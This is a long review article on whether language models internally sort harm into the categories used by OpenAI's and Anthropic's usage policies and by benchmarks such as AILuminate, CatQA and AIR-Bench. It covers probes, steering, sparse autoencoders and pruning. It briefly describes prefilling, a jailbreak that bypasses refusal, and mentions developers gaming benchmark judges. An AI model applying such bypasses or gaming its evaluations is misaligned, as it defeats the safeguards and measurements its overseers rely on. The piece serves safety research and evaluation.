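# Whether language models divide harm into the categories that content policies and safety benchmarks use

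## What it would mean for a model to have categories of harm

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write text that helps someone commit fraud, find a stranger's address or build a weapon. The companies that run them forbid such uses in their usage policies, and outside bodies test how the models respond to dangerous requests. Both usually work from a harm taxonomy, a human-made list of kinds of harm, called harm categories. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test from the industry association MLCommons, which grades a chatbot separately on 12 categories, including hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons.

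A chatbot can get different grades on weapons, hate and privacy without having a separate internal category for each. The grades are based only on its answers, so a model with a single internal measure of harm could do well on weapons, middling on hate and badly on privacy. Suppose the model usually refuses requests that score above 0.5 on that measure, and that requests about weapons typically score 0.9, hateful requests 0.6, and requests for private data 0.4. It would then fail on privacy even though nothing inside it is specific to privacy.

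At least three internal arrangements could produce such grades. Each category might have its own mechanism, so that one leads the model to decline to write a racist joke and a separate one leads it to decline to give out a neighbour's bank details. The model might instead place every request on a single axis from harmless to harmful, whatever the topic. Or it might have a shared mechanism that responds to harm of any kind, with smaller additions for hate, privacy or weapons.

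A model's categories of harm need not match those in a taxonomy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, and adds that it need not match any category people could name. A model could conceivably group phishing emails with fake cancer cures because both deceive the reader, while a taxonomy puts the first under fraud and the second under health advice.

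### Hazard, harm and risk

Benchmark designers use "harm" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Ghosh and colleagues follow the OECD in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper (Perset and Aranda, 2024), illustrates risk with a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. The paper also distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damage to property, communities or the environment, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

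If a chatbot prints a stranger's bank login, the login is the hazard. The harm occurs when somebody empties the account, and the risk depends on how likely that is and how much money the account held. Ghosh and colleagues state that their taxonomy sorts hazardous content in responses and that they did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm. Experiments on the inside of models have the same limit because they work with the text of requests and answers. If a model has categories of harm, they are primarily categories of text, and they reflect consequences in the world only as far as those can be inferred from the text.

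### Four abilities that people call a concept of harm

The phrase "the model's concept of harm" covers several distinct abilities. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates four and measures each in a different way. A request for an email that tricks a pensioner into giving up a bank password can illustrate all four.

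Harm recognition is the model's internal judgement that a request is harmful. A researcher can test it by asking the model to classify pairs of harmful and benign requests and counting the correct answers. Refusal is when the model declines a request, for whatever reason. Orgad and colleagues detect it by searching the answer for keywords. A model can refuse a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process.

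Harmful generation is the model's ability to produce a usable email when it does not refuse. To observe it, researchers have to bypass refusal with a jailbreak, a technique that circumvents the model's safety training. One such technique is prefilling, in which researchers write the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. Orgad and colleagues then score the answer between 0 and 1 for both willingness and specific, relevant content, so a vague answer scores low even if the model did not refuse. The fourth ability is explanation, which means saying what is wrong with such an email and whom it would hurt. They use another language model to judge the explanations.

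In principle, a model could have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a model trained on no chemistry might recognise a request for a nerve agent as harmful but be unable to answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from the question of whether models that refuse harmful instructions also understand harmfulness. Orgad and colleagues ask whether models use the same parameters to write malware and to explain why malware is dangerous.

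Categories of harm can also share some of these abilities more than others. A model could refuse every kind of harmful request through one shared mechanism, yet use unrelated parts of its network to write phishing emails and to give instructions for making explosives. The opposite is also conceivable. The claim that a model's handling of harm is "unified" is therefore unclear unless it names the ability, since evidence that refusal is unified is not evidence that recognition is, let alone generation.

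### The instruments

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an **activation**. For the last word of "How do I pick a lock", a mid-sized model may compute about four thousand numbers at its twelfth layer. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, where texts that the model processes in similar ways tend to lie close together.

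A **direction** is an arrow (a vector) in that space. If each point in the space had only two numbers, polite messages might gather around (1, 2) and rude ones around (4, 2). Moving to the right would then mean moving towards rudeness. The claim that concepts generally correspond to such arrows is called the linear representation hypothesis. Much of the evidence about harm relies on this hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation in some settings, with known counterexamples.

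The simplest way to find a direction is the **difference of means**. The researcher averages the activations over one set of prompts, averages them over another set, and subtracts:

v = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Here h is an activation. In the two-number example, the rudeness direction is (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0). With a real model, comparing the activations for a hundred requests for racist jokes with those for a hundred requests for jokes about the weather would give a candidate direction for hate.

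**Cosine similarity** compares two vectors by the angle between them, regardless of their lengths. The formula is u·v / (|u||v|), where u·v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u| and |v| are their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 0) and (3, 3) are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is about 0.71.

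A **linear probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations:

f(h) = σ(w·h + b)

The weights w and the offset b come from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A probe trained on activations from requests about job scams and from harmless questions should give a number near 1 for a new request about a job scam. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trains one such probe for each kind of harm and uses its w as the direction for that kind.

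**Steering** changes an activation while the model runs. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. If a model starts to decline requests for a pancake recipe once a researcher adds a supposed refusal direction, the direction has some influence on refusal. One can also take a direction out:

h′ = h − (h·v / |v|²) v

This leaves an activation with no component along v. For a rude message at (4, 2), with v = (3, 0), the result is (0, 2). The first coordinate, which distinguished rude messages from polite ones, is now 0.

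A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a separate small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. A request about forging a passport might activate thirty features out of tens of thousands. If one of the thirty also responds to texts about visas and border checks, a researcher might label it "identity documents". SAEs are useful for the present question because researchers don't have to specify the categories beforehand, whereas a probe can only detect the categories in its labels. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the features are not a unique decomposition, so a different dictionary could divide the same activations differently.

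**Pruning** sets some of a model's parameters to zero to test which abilities suffer. Parameters are the numbers set in training, which stay the same from one text to the next. Orgad and colleagues compare pruning to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer what a part of the brain does from the abilities a patient loses when it is damaged. They score each parameter by W × ∂L/∂W, where W is the parameter's value and L is the loss, which is large when the model assigns a low probability to a given harmful answer. A negative score means that zeroing the parameter would make the answer less likely, so the parameter helps to produce it. They then spare any parameter that also ranks high for ordinary tasks. One could, for example, zero the parameters that matter most for writing malware, then check whether the model still writes malware and whether it can still name the capital of France.

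### Why finding information does not show that the model uses it

A probe is a classifier trained separately from the model, and the information it finds may play no part in what the model does. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this as a main limitation of the method. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of a model that plays the board game Othello. The model's activations might contain only the history of moves, and a powerful enough probe that had learned the rules could work out the position of the pieces from that history, so its success would be evidence about the probe rather than the model.

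Even information that is present in a model's activations may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets. Someone who could only use the map to mop up spilled milk would not be using that information.

As partial remedies, Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and running a control task, in which the researcher retrains the probe on the same examples with random labels. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, it reveals little about the model. Researchers still have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposes removing a property from the activations and measuring what happens to the model's behaviour.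 If the behaviour changes, the model was relying on some of the removed information.

Interventions can also be hard to interpret. If behaviour does not change, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, or later layers may compensate. If it does change, the intervention may have affected several features at once. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A successful intervention shows that a component matters for a behaviour, but there may still be several explanations of what it does. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit of pruning, which can show that some parameters are necessary for a behaviour without showing that they are sufficient. Interpretation also depends on what counts as use. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several disciplines understand representation, allows that one internal system may use a state produced by another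 with no immediate effect on outward behaviour. A model might recognise harm in this sense and still answer the request.

A probe that distinguishes requests for passwords from racist jokes about immigrants with near-perfect accuracy may be detecting only the difference in topic. A language model has to represent passwords and immigrants differently to write about either, and it would do so even if it didn't represent harm.

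### What each arrangement predicts

If each category has a separate mechanism, a probe trained to tell hateful from harmless text should do little better than guessing on requests for private data. The directions for the two categories should be at roughly right angles, provided each is found by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic. Harmful requests should cluster by category, and the harmful clusters should not all lie on one side of the harmless ones. Pruning the parameters the model uses to write malware should barely change its ability to write hate speech. When an intervention on one category affects another, the effect is called transfer.

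If harm lies on a single axis, the probe for hate should also work on privacy, cosine similarities should be close to 1, and an intervention built from one category should affect the others about as much as its own. Separate clusters would not count against this view, because the difference in topic will keep questions about passwords apart from jokes about immigrants under any of the three arrangements. But going from a harmless to a harmful request on the same topic should move the activation in the same direction whatever the topic is, though perhaps further for some topics than for others.

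For a shared core with additions, one can write the direction of a category c as a sum:

v_c = g + r_c

Here g is the part that all categories share and r_c is the part specific to c. Researchers estimate g, the general harm direction, by pooling harmful prompts from all categories and contrasting them with harmless ones. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) computes v_c from harmful and matched harmless prompts, then subtracts its component along the general direction, as in the rudeness example. The remainder is r_c, the category residual.

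This arrangement predicts intermediate results. A probe for hate should catch some requests for private data and miss others. Harmful requests should share a shift away from harmless ones, but also split by category in ways that topic does not explain. An intervention on one category should affect others too, but work best on the category it targets. The most informative test is to remove g and examine what remains. On the single-axis view, that is only the topic. On the mixed view, the residual for privacy should still help to tell harmful from harmless requests about private data, but be of little use for hate.

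Where a model falls between the two extremes depends on how large the residuals are relative to g. If the residuals of different categories are orthogonal to each other and to g, and each is as long as g, the cosine similarity between two categories is 0.5. If the residuals are half as long as g, it is 0.8. The three arrangements therefore differ by degree, and an experiment is more likely to find a proportion between the two parts than to single out one arrangement. That proportion may also vary by category.

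However, a moderate similarity can arise without any shared core. If hateful requests, requests for private data and one common set of harmless prompts sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the two arrows from the harmless corner to the harmful ones meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. The two kinds of harm have nothing in common here except the harmless prompts that the researcher compared them with. Matching the harmless prompts to each category by topic reduces the problem, because the topic then largely cancels out.

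Transfer between categories can be misleading. Some requests belong to two categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. If the malware examples include such requests, an effect on privacy is to be expected. Orgad and colleagues leave these requests out when they take parameters from one category and test on another. Damage to the model can also look like transfer, because a model that can no longer write coherent text will produce fewer harmful answers of every kind. Only testing the model on ordinary tasks can distinguish damage from transfer.

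## How two companies' usage policies divide harm

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, divides its *Usage policies* (2026, effective November 20) into five headings: "Protect people", "Respect privacy", "Keep young people safe", "Empower people" and "Training and developing models". Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists fifteen "universal usage standards", which are prohibitions for every user, in its *Usage Policy* (2026, effective November 12). Anthropic also sets conditions for uses that it allows but regards as high-risk. These uses are recommendations in eleven areas, such as medicine, credit and housing, and six kinds of physical action by hardware that Claude controls, such as steering a vehicle where people may be present.

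Anthropic's policy has fifteen headings and OpenAI's has five, but they cover many of the same harms. OpenAI bans harassment, terrorism, weapons development and hacking under one heading, "Protect people", while Anthropic spreads them over four standards.

### Five principles of division

Both companies use more than one principle to divide their lists. Some headings depend on who is hurt. Both companies have a heading for harm to children, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also forbids "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its own models. Other headings depend on the law. Anthropic's first standard bans whatever is illegal where the user lives, so what it covers varies with local law.

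Who is acting matters too. Anthropic bars the use of Claude to suggest whom to arrest or how to sentence them, and OpenAI requires its own approval for police, intelligence and national security work. Anthropic's standard on computer systems depends on technical means, so it covers hacking a hospital as well as hacking a games company. Its standard on platform abuse mostly protects Anthropic itself, for example from stolen payment cards and people who open a second account after a ban.

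Because these principles cut across each other, one act can fall under several headings. Anthropic lists malware both under computer systems and under fraud. A researcher who wanted to train one probe per heading would have to put the same malware request in both sets of examples or choose between them. The two companies also file the same conduct in different places:

| Conduct | OpenAI | Anthropic |
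|---|---|---|
| Cheating on schoolwork | "Empower people" | Fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices |
| Infringing intellectual property | "Protect people", in the same item as hacking | Illegal activity |
| Scoring people by their social behaviour | "Respect privacy" | Surveillance |
| Shaming someone for their body shape | "Keep young people safe", for minors | Cruel or psychologically harmful conduct, for anyone |
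| Gambling for real money | "Protect people" | No item of its own |
| Training a rival model on outputs | A heading of its own | Platform abuse |

### Rules that depend on facts outside the request

Some rules depend on facts that a request does not contain. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to grade five hundred answers to algebra problems. OpenAI allows a teacher to do this but forbids it if the grades will help train a model meant as a substitute for OpenAI's own. The ban also applies to outputs that someone obtained for another purpose and later supplied for training. In that case, the violation depends on something that happens after ChatGPT answers.

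OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the new heading as a clarification of existing restrictions. On the day the update took effect, OpenAI also published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which presents training on a model's outputs as a safety issue because it can transfer the model's capabilities without its safeguards. That concern is real, but it applies equally to capable models that don't compete with OpenAI's. The ban leaves those models out, so its scope depends more on competition than on danger.

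Professional licences raise the same difficulty. OpenAI forbids building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Two apps could send ChatGPT the same question about a will, but only one might have a lawyer check the answers.

Whether a request is allowed can also depend on authorisation. Anthropic lets users look for vulnerabilities in a computer system if its owner has agreed, so a request to find a way into a server may come from a paid tester or a thief. Users can claim to have permission, but Claude usually cannot check. Anthropic handles part of this problem outside the conversation, through a Cyber Verification Program in which customers apply for adjusted safeguards. It also states that a blocked answer does not by itself mean the user broke the rules.

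No experiment on activations could find a category that matches these items exactly, because a permitted request and a forbidden one can have the same text, and the model then computes the same activations for both. At most, a model could have a category for requests that look like unauthorised hacking. Other items depend much less on outside facts. For example, a request for a speech inciting violence against a religious group usually contains what is wrong with it.

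### Election deception, sexual content and financial advice

A forged newspaper page that gives the wrong date for an election falls under "Empower people" in OpenAI's policy, which covers both election interference and impersonation. The same page breaks at least three of Anthropic's standards: those on disinformation, deceptive campaigns and democratic processes. If the forger also broke into the electoral roll, Anthropic's standards on critical infrastructure and computer systems would apply as well.

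The companies also disagree about honest campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that the company bans campaign messages at scale, true or not, to give society more time to adapt to AI. The ban covers a truthful fundraising email to ten thousand supporters, even if a person reviews it first, but not help with a speech that a politician will deliver. Anthropic's restrictions on campaign messages mostly concern deception and intimidation, and they do not rule out the truthful email. OpenAI puts the email and the forgery in a single item, but a model that sorted texts by whether they deceive would separate them.

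Anthropic's policy is stricter than OpenAI's on sexually explicit content between adults. It has a separate standard against depictions of sex acts, fetish content and erotic chats, with no exception for fiction or consenting adults. OpenAI's policy does not mention consensual adult content. Its rules on sexual material concern violence, lack of consent or people under 18, and they govern what users may do without determining what ChatGPT will agree to write. A sexually explicit scene between two adults therefore breaks Anthropic's rules because of its topic, whereas under OpenAI's rules the reader's age may matter. A probe trained on Anthropic's category might detect only sexual topics.

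Anthropic's policy classes personal financial advice as a high-risk use, not a prohibited one. It allows a recommendation to buy a particular fund if a qualified person reviews it first and the client knows that AI was involved. A general explanation of how funds work requires neither review nor disclosure. Loan decisions fall under a separate area, "Credit". OpenAI's policy covers financial advice under its item on licences, which does not name finance, and automated "financial activities and credit" under its rule against high-stakes actions without human review. Under both policies, the same fund recommendation can be acceptable or not, depending on who checked it.

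### Why the categories move

Anthropic's policies have put hacking in three different categories, though the act itself has stayed much the same. An early version listed unauthorised access to computers under "abusive or fraudulent content", together with spam and scams. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 6 of that year, lists it under privacy and identity. Since September 15, 2025, it has had its own section. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes this change to the growing abilities of AI agents and the risk of cyberattacks at scale.

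OpenAI changed its policy on military work for reasons closer to business. The Intercept (2024) reported that the company had banned "military and warfare" as an activity with a high risk of physical harm, and removed the phrase on January 10, 2024. The old wording would seemingly have ruled out lucrative work for the US Department of Defense. According to The Decoder, a spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. A more specific reason, quoted by Verdict, is that OpenAI was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and it was unclear whether the old rule allowed this. The current policy still bans weapons development but requires review and approval for national security work, so a category that OpenAI once defined by physical danger now depends largely on who the customer is.

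Anthropic has loosened its rules on political content twice since June 2024, when it banned all advocacy for a candidate or party. In 2025, after users complained that this hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, Anthropic limited the ban to deception, disruption and the targeting of voters. In *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, Rijo (2026) compared the 2025 and 2026 versions and found that Anthropic had also dropped the rule against personalised targeting. The truthful fundraising email was therefore forbidden in 2024, allowed in 2025 unless the campaign targeted it at individuals, and allowed in November 2026 even if targeted, as long as it broke no other rule.

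A company can also add a category without prohibiting anything new. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had found state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already banned this, but the rules were spread across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so it gathered them into the new standard on deceptive campaigns. Grading the same Claude answers by the 2025 headings and then by the 2026 ones could therefore produce different scores for fraud and for elections.

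Legislation also changes the categories. OpenAI wrote in its changelog that it updated its policies on January 29, 2025 to clarify "prohibitions under applicable laws". Several items now under "Respect privacy" closely match practices that the European Union's AI Act has banned since February 2, 2025, such as inferring people's emotions at work or at school.

### How far company policies agree

The most systematic comparison of such lists is *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024). Its researchers read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and sixteen company policies from nine developers, which they combined into thirteen sets. They went through every line by hand and avoided language models, which might have invented risks that were not there. Then they grouped the specific risks they had found into broader categories, level by level:

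- 314 specific risks, such as trolling or doxxing
- 45 categories, such as harassment
- 16 wider groups, such as hate and toxicity
- 4 top-level classes: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks

Only four of the 45 categories appeared in all thirteen sets of company policies: harassment, unlawful activity in general, and two privacy categories (privacy violations and types of sensitive data). Celebrating suffering, monetised sexual content and child sexual abuse content were each missing from only one set. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, explicitly covered non-consensual nudity. No company covered the disempowerment of workers, although a 2023 US executive order did.

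Two policies may also forbid the same category of harm but name different risks within it. Harassment, for example, comprises eleven specific risks, including bullying, threats and doxxing, and no company named more than six of them.

Local law accounts for some of the differences. Only DeepSeek and Baidu, both based in China, had rules against disrupting social order, and each of their policies covered more than 90% of the categories in China's regulation of generative AI. The researchers warn that a longer list of prohibitions is not always better, because some of the Chinese ones, such as the ban on "subverting state power", amount to censorship.

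The figure of 314 also depends a good deal on how the researchers counted. For discrimination, they combined each kind of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and pregnancy, which gave 60 risks. Combining privacy violations with types of data in the same way gave another 72. Together these make up 132 of the 314, or about 42%. If the researchers had listed activities and characteristics separately, the total would be much smaller, even though the policies would forbid the same things. The count is therefore poor evidence of how many kinds of harm there are for a model to distinguish.

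Companies have since revised many of these policies. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic now both ban non-consensual intimate imagery by name. OpenAI has repeatedly changed its rule on professional advice. The 2024 wording quoted in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* listed legal, medical and financial advice. By October 2025, as Practice Source noted, the rule referred to advice that requires a licence, with law and medicine as the examples. It now concerns those who build or offer tools for others. The percentages describe the policies of early 2024, but the taxonomy is still the basis of a benchmark, AIR-Bench.

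### What a policy category is for

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make its usage policy part of the contract with each user, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* do the same for companies. One purpose of the categories is therefore to let people find out beforehand what could make them lose their account. Overlap between categories does little to hinder this and can even help. A campaign manager and a marketing agency both need to learn that they may not invent supporters, but the manager will probably look under elections and the agency under deceptive campaigns.

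Categories also serve enforcement by helping a company decide what to look for and what to do about it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002%. To estimate that share, the company first had to decide what counted as a violation. Investigators may also have to look well beyond a single request for evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators started with some AI-generated social media posts and arrived at a website of copied academic work, whose operators had tried to hide their Russian origins. In response, OpenAI banned the accounts.

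Different violations also call for different responses. Both companies report child sexual abuse material, but not spam, to outside bodies. They would therefore need separate categories for the two even if a model refused both through the same mechanism.

Categories also help determine who is liable when something goes wrong. Under Anthropic's high-risk rules, the qualified person who reviews financial advice remains responsible for its accuracy. DeepSeek and Baidu go further and state in their disclaimers that users bear all the risks of using their services.

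A policy can do all this whether or not the model has a separate representation of fraud, privacy or elections, so a mismatch between the policy's headings and the model's internals is not in itself a fault. The mismatch matters when people use such headings to predict how a model will behave, as readers of benchmarks such as AILuminate are encouraged to do.

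## How evaluation suites divide harm and how models score in each division

MLCommons sorts AILuminate's twelve hazards into three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. The nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property. Sexual content and specialised advice are contextual hazards, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as harmful in some settings and harmless in others. Testers can omit these two if they don't matter for the application. The makers of a storytelling app for adults might skip testing for sexual content, for instance, but hate is part of a minimum standard for every system.

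### From a prompt to a grade

Three companies supplied the prompts in roughly equal numbers. The English version has 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 per hazard in each half. MLCommons keeps the official half secret so that developers cannot tune their chatbots to it. Every prompt imitates a malicious or vulnerable user. Some ask outright, while others know a little about AI safety and add a cover story, such as being a safety researcher. None is an expert who adapts after each refusal. MLCommons publishes results for English and French.

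A chatbot gets its grade for privacy in five steps:

1. MLCommons sends it the official privacy prompts one at a time and records a single answer to each, with no follow-up.
2. Several language models judge whether each answer violates a written standard, and a rule combines their verdicts into one. MLCommons does not disclose the models or the rule, because a developer could otherwise use them to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score.
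3. The software calculates the percentage of answers that violate the standard: S = 100 × (violating answers / all answers).
4. It divides S by a reference score. To set that score, MLCommons takes the two best performers among models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two results for the hazard.
5. It converts the ratio into a grade, except that the top grade depends on S alone.

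| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers violate the standard |
| Very Good | At most half the reference percentage |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference percentage |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference percentage |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference percentage |

The overall grade comes from the same calculation over the answers for all hazards.

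Because each hazard has its own reference score, the grades don't show which hazard a chatbot fails on most often. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers to 30 of the 1,000 prompts about hate, where the reference score is 1%, and to 60 of the 1,000 about specialised advice, where it is 8%. Its violation rates are 3 times and 0.75 times the reference scores, so it gets Poor for hate and Good for specialised advice, although it failed twice as often on advice.

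The judging models also make mistakes. MLCommons designed the ensemble to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable answers. The same ensemble also scores the reference models, which offsets much of this error, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that the error band around a result can span more than one grade.

A more basic problem is that each hazard grade depends on the category of the prompt, whatever is wrong with the answer. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a defamation prompt whose answer contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime. The violation counts against the chatbot's defamation grade. The human raters whose labels trained the judges only had to decide whether an answer was unacceptable under any hazard, not which one. A hazard grade therefore shows how a chatbot handles one category of prompts, but not necessarily what kind of harm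 its answers contain.

### What counts as a violation

What counts as a violation differs by hazard. For most crimes, a chatbot may describe the crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse it, so an account of how a famous fraud worked can be acceptable. For child sexual exploitation, describing the abuse is itself a violation. For hate, a chatbot may demean people for their profession or political affiliation, but not for a sensitive personal characteristic.

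AILuminate's specialised advice category covers health, finance, law and elections. An answer passes if it includes a disclaimer, and raters ignore whether the advice is true. A chatbot would therefore violate the standard if it gave the correct opening hours of a polling station with no disclaimer or link to an official source, but not if it gave the wrong hours and told the user to check them. The usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic treat elections mainly as a matter of deception and interference, but AILuminate has no category for disinformation, so a forged newspaper page with the wrong election date would presumably count as election advice without a disclaimer.

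Other category boundaries follow criminal law more than danger. Making nerve gas falls under indiscriminate weapons, a physical hazard. Illegally making a pistol falls under nonviolent crimes, a nonphysical hazard that also includes money laundering and hacking. A model that represented harm by how badly people could get hurt would place making a pistol closer to making nerve gas.

### Where the lists come from

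Experiments on model internals need many harmful prompts with category labels, which researchers often take from existing benchmarks. Two of these benchmarks, HEx-PHI and CatQA, have the same eleven categories, which come from company policies.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) introduced HEx-PHI, a benchmark based on the lists of prohibited uses that OpenAI and Meta published at the time. It contains 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories, taken partly from earlier collections of adversarial prompts and partly from language models. OpenAI's list was the main template, and its categories for economic harm and political campaigning have no counterpart in Meta's.

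The list leaves out three uses that OpenAI restricted: tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis or treatment, and high-risk government decisions. The stated reason is that OpenAI's models did not prevent these uses. The models mostly complied when asked for a treatment plan or for help with a visa decision. Tailored financial advice stayed on the list. Leaving out forbidden uses that models readily help with may make a model's handling of forbidden requests look more uniform than it is in later experiments.

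CatQA comes from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024), a paper about restoring a model's safety training after further training has weakened it. The researchers reused the eleven categories but drew up five subcategories for each themselves, with help from an unnamed language model without safety alignment. They collected ten questions for each of the 55 subcategories, 550 in total.

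Some of the 55 subcategories are hard to tell apart. "Weapon" is a subcategory of illegal activity, and "weapon making" is one of physical harm. The sample questions for "religious intolerance" and "terrorism and extremism" both ask, in almost the same words, how to fake a news story that links a group to terrorism. Other labels fit their questions badly, such as "adult-themed humor", whose sample question is about drugging someone for sex without consent. If probes for such subcategories turn out similar, the similarity may come from the questions.

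All 55 sample questions also begin with "How can I", and several ask how to avoid getting caught. A direction that all subcategories share could partly reflect this phrasing unless the harmless questions are phrased the same way. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) steers models with a separate direction for each CatQA category. It reduces the problem by having GPT-4 make each harmful question harmless with as few changes as possible.

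Both lists still reflect company policies from 2023. OpenAI's current policy does not mention consensual adult content, but "erotic text" is still one of CatQA's subcategories.

Other suites have similar origins. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *AIR-BENCH 2024* that HarmBench, a set of harmful requests in seven categories, refers to four company policies as well as research on misuse. For *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined government and industry standards, AI company policies and earlier benchmarks, with AILuminate among their sources, then merged near-duplicates into 15 categories. MLCommons chose AILuminate's hazards by consensus in a working group open to anyone. Because the makers of these lists often worked from the same documents or from each other's lists, the presence of a privacy category in so many of them is weak evidence that privacy is a natural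 kind of harm.

The lists cover different harms even though they share sources. Zeng and colleagues compared three benchmarks with the 45 broader categories of AIR 2024, the taxonomy drawn from government and company policies. HEx-PHI covered 23 of them, HarmBench covered 12, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier collections, covered 32. None of the three covered automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan.

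### How far human labels overlap

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from Peking University, gives some idea of whether people can distinguish such categories. Human annotators and AI together labelled 265,000 pairs of questions and answers with 19 harm categories, and one pair could have several labels.

The labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55. If each applied to 5% of the pairs, about 57% of the pairs with one label would also have the other. Insults also overlapped noticeably with discrimination, and privacy violations with cybercrime. Most other correlations were low or negative, and Ji and colleagues conclude from this that their categories distinguish harmful behaviours effectively. But their design made low correlations more likely, because they generated the prompts for each category separately, with guidelines and examples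 for that category, so many pairs were probably about only one kind of harm.

Ji and colleagues also observed that finer categories overlap more. A single category for financial wrongdoing would hardly overlap with its neighbours, but it would group a bank robber with a corrupt accountant. Splitting the category separates the two, but many cases then belong to both halves. Annotators also disagreed about some labels.

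The same problem appeared when Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on their data. The classifier separated safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy, but assigned exactly the right categories in only 71.3% of cases. Some drop was to be expected with 19 labels to choose from instead of two. Ji and colleagues partly blame biased annotation and the overlap between categories.

Researchers can also group prompts by similarity of wording and meaning. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to five public benchmarks and settled on six clusters. Their separation score was 0.47, where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and values near 0 mean overlapping ones. The benchmarks filled the clusters unevenly, with one concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. In a similar analysis of AILuminate's prompts, Ghosh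 and colleagues obtained 13 clusters and had GPT-4 name them. It named two clusters "violent crimes" and two "intellectual property", so at most eleven of the twelve hazards had a cluster of their own. These clusters reflect the prompts' topics, which would differ even if none of the prompts involved harm.

### How scores differ by category

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models on AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts for the 314 specific risks in AIR 2024. GPT-4o graded the answers, and each model's main score was the percentage of requests it refused. Average scores ranged from 15% for Databricks's DBRX Instruct to 89% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

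Models refused requests for hate speech most consistently, and requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law were among those they refused least. The Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of requests in most of the categories that Anthropic's policy covered, but less than 20% of requests for such advice. Part of this gap comes from scoring, because Zeng and colleagues generally gave detailed help a 0 even if it came with an ethical disclaimer. A careful answer about medication that tells the user to see a doctor could therefore fail on AIR-Bench and pass on AILuminate.

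Refusal rates also varied within categories. Models mostly refused to write hate speech about age, but many wrote it about gender, occupation or genetic information. Within the self-harm category, they refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. Uneven scores aren't enough to show separate mechanisms, because the same reasoning would imply one for each kind of hate speech, which is hard to believe.

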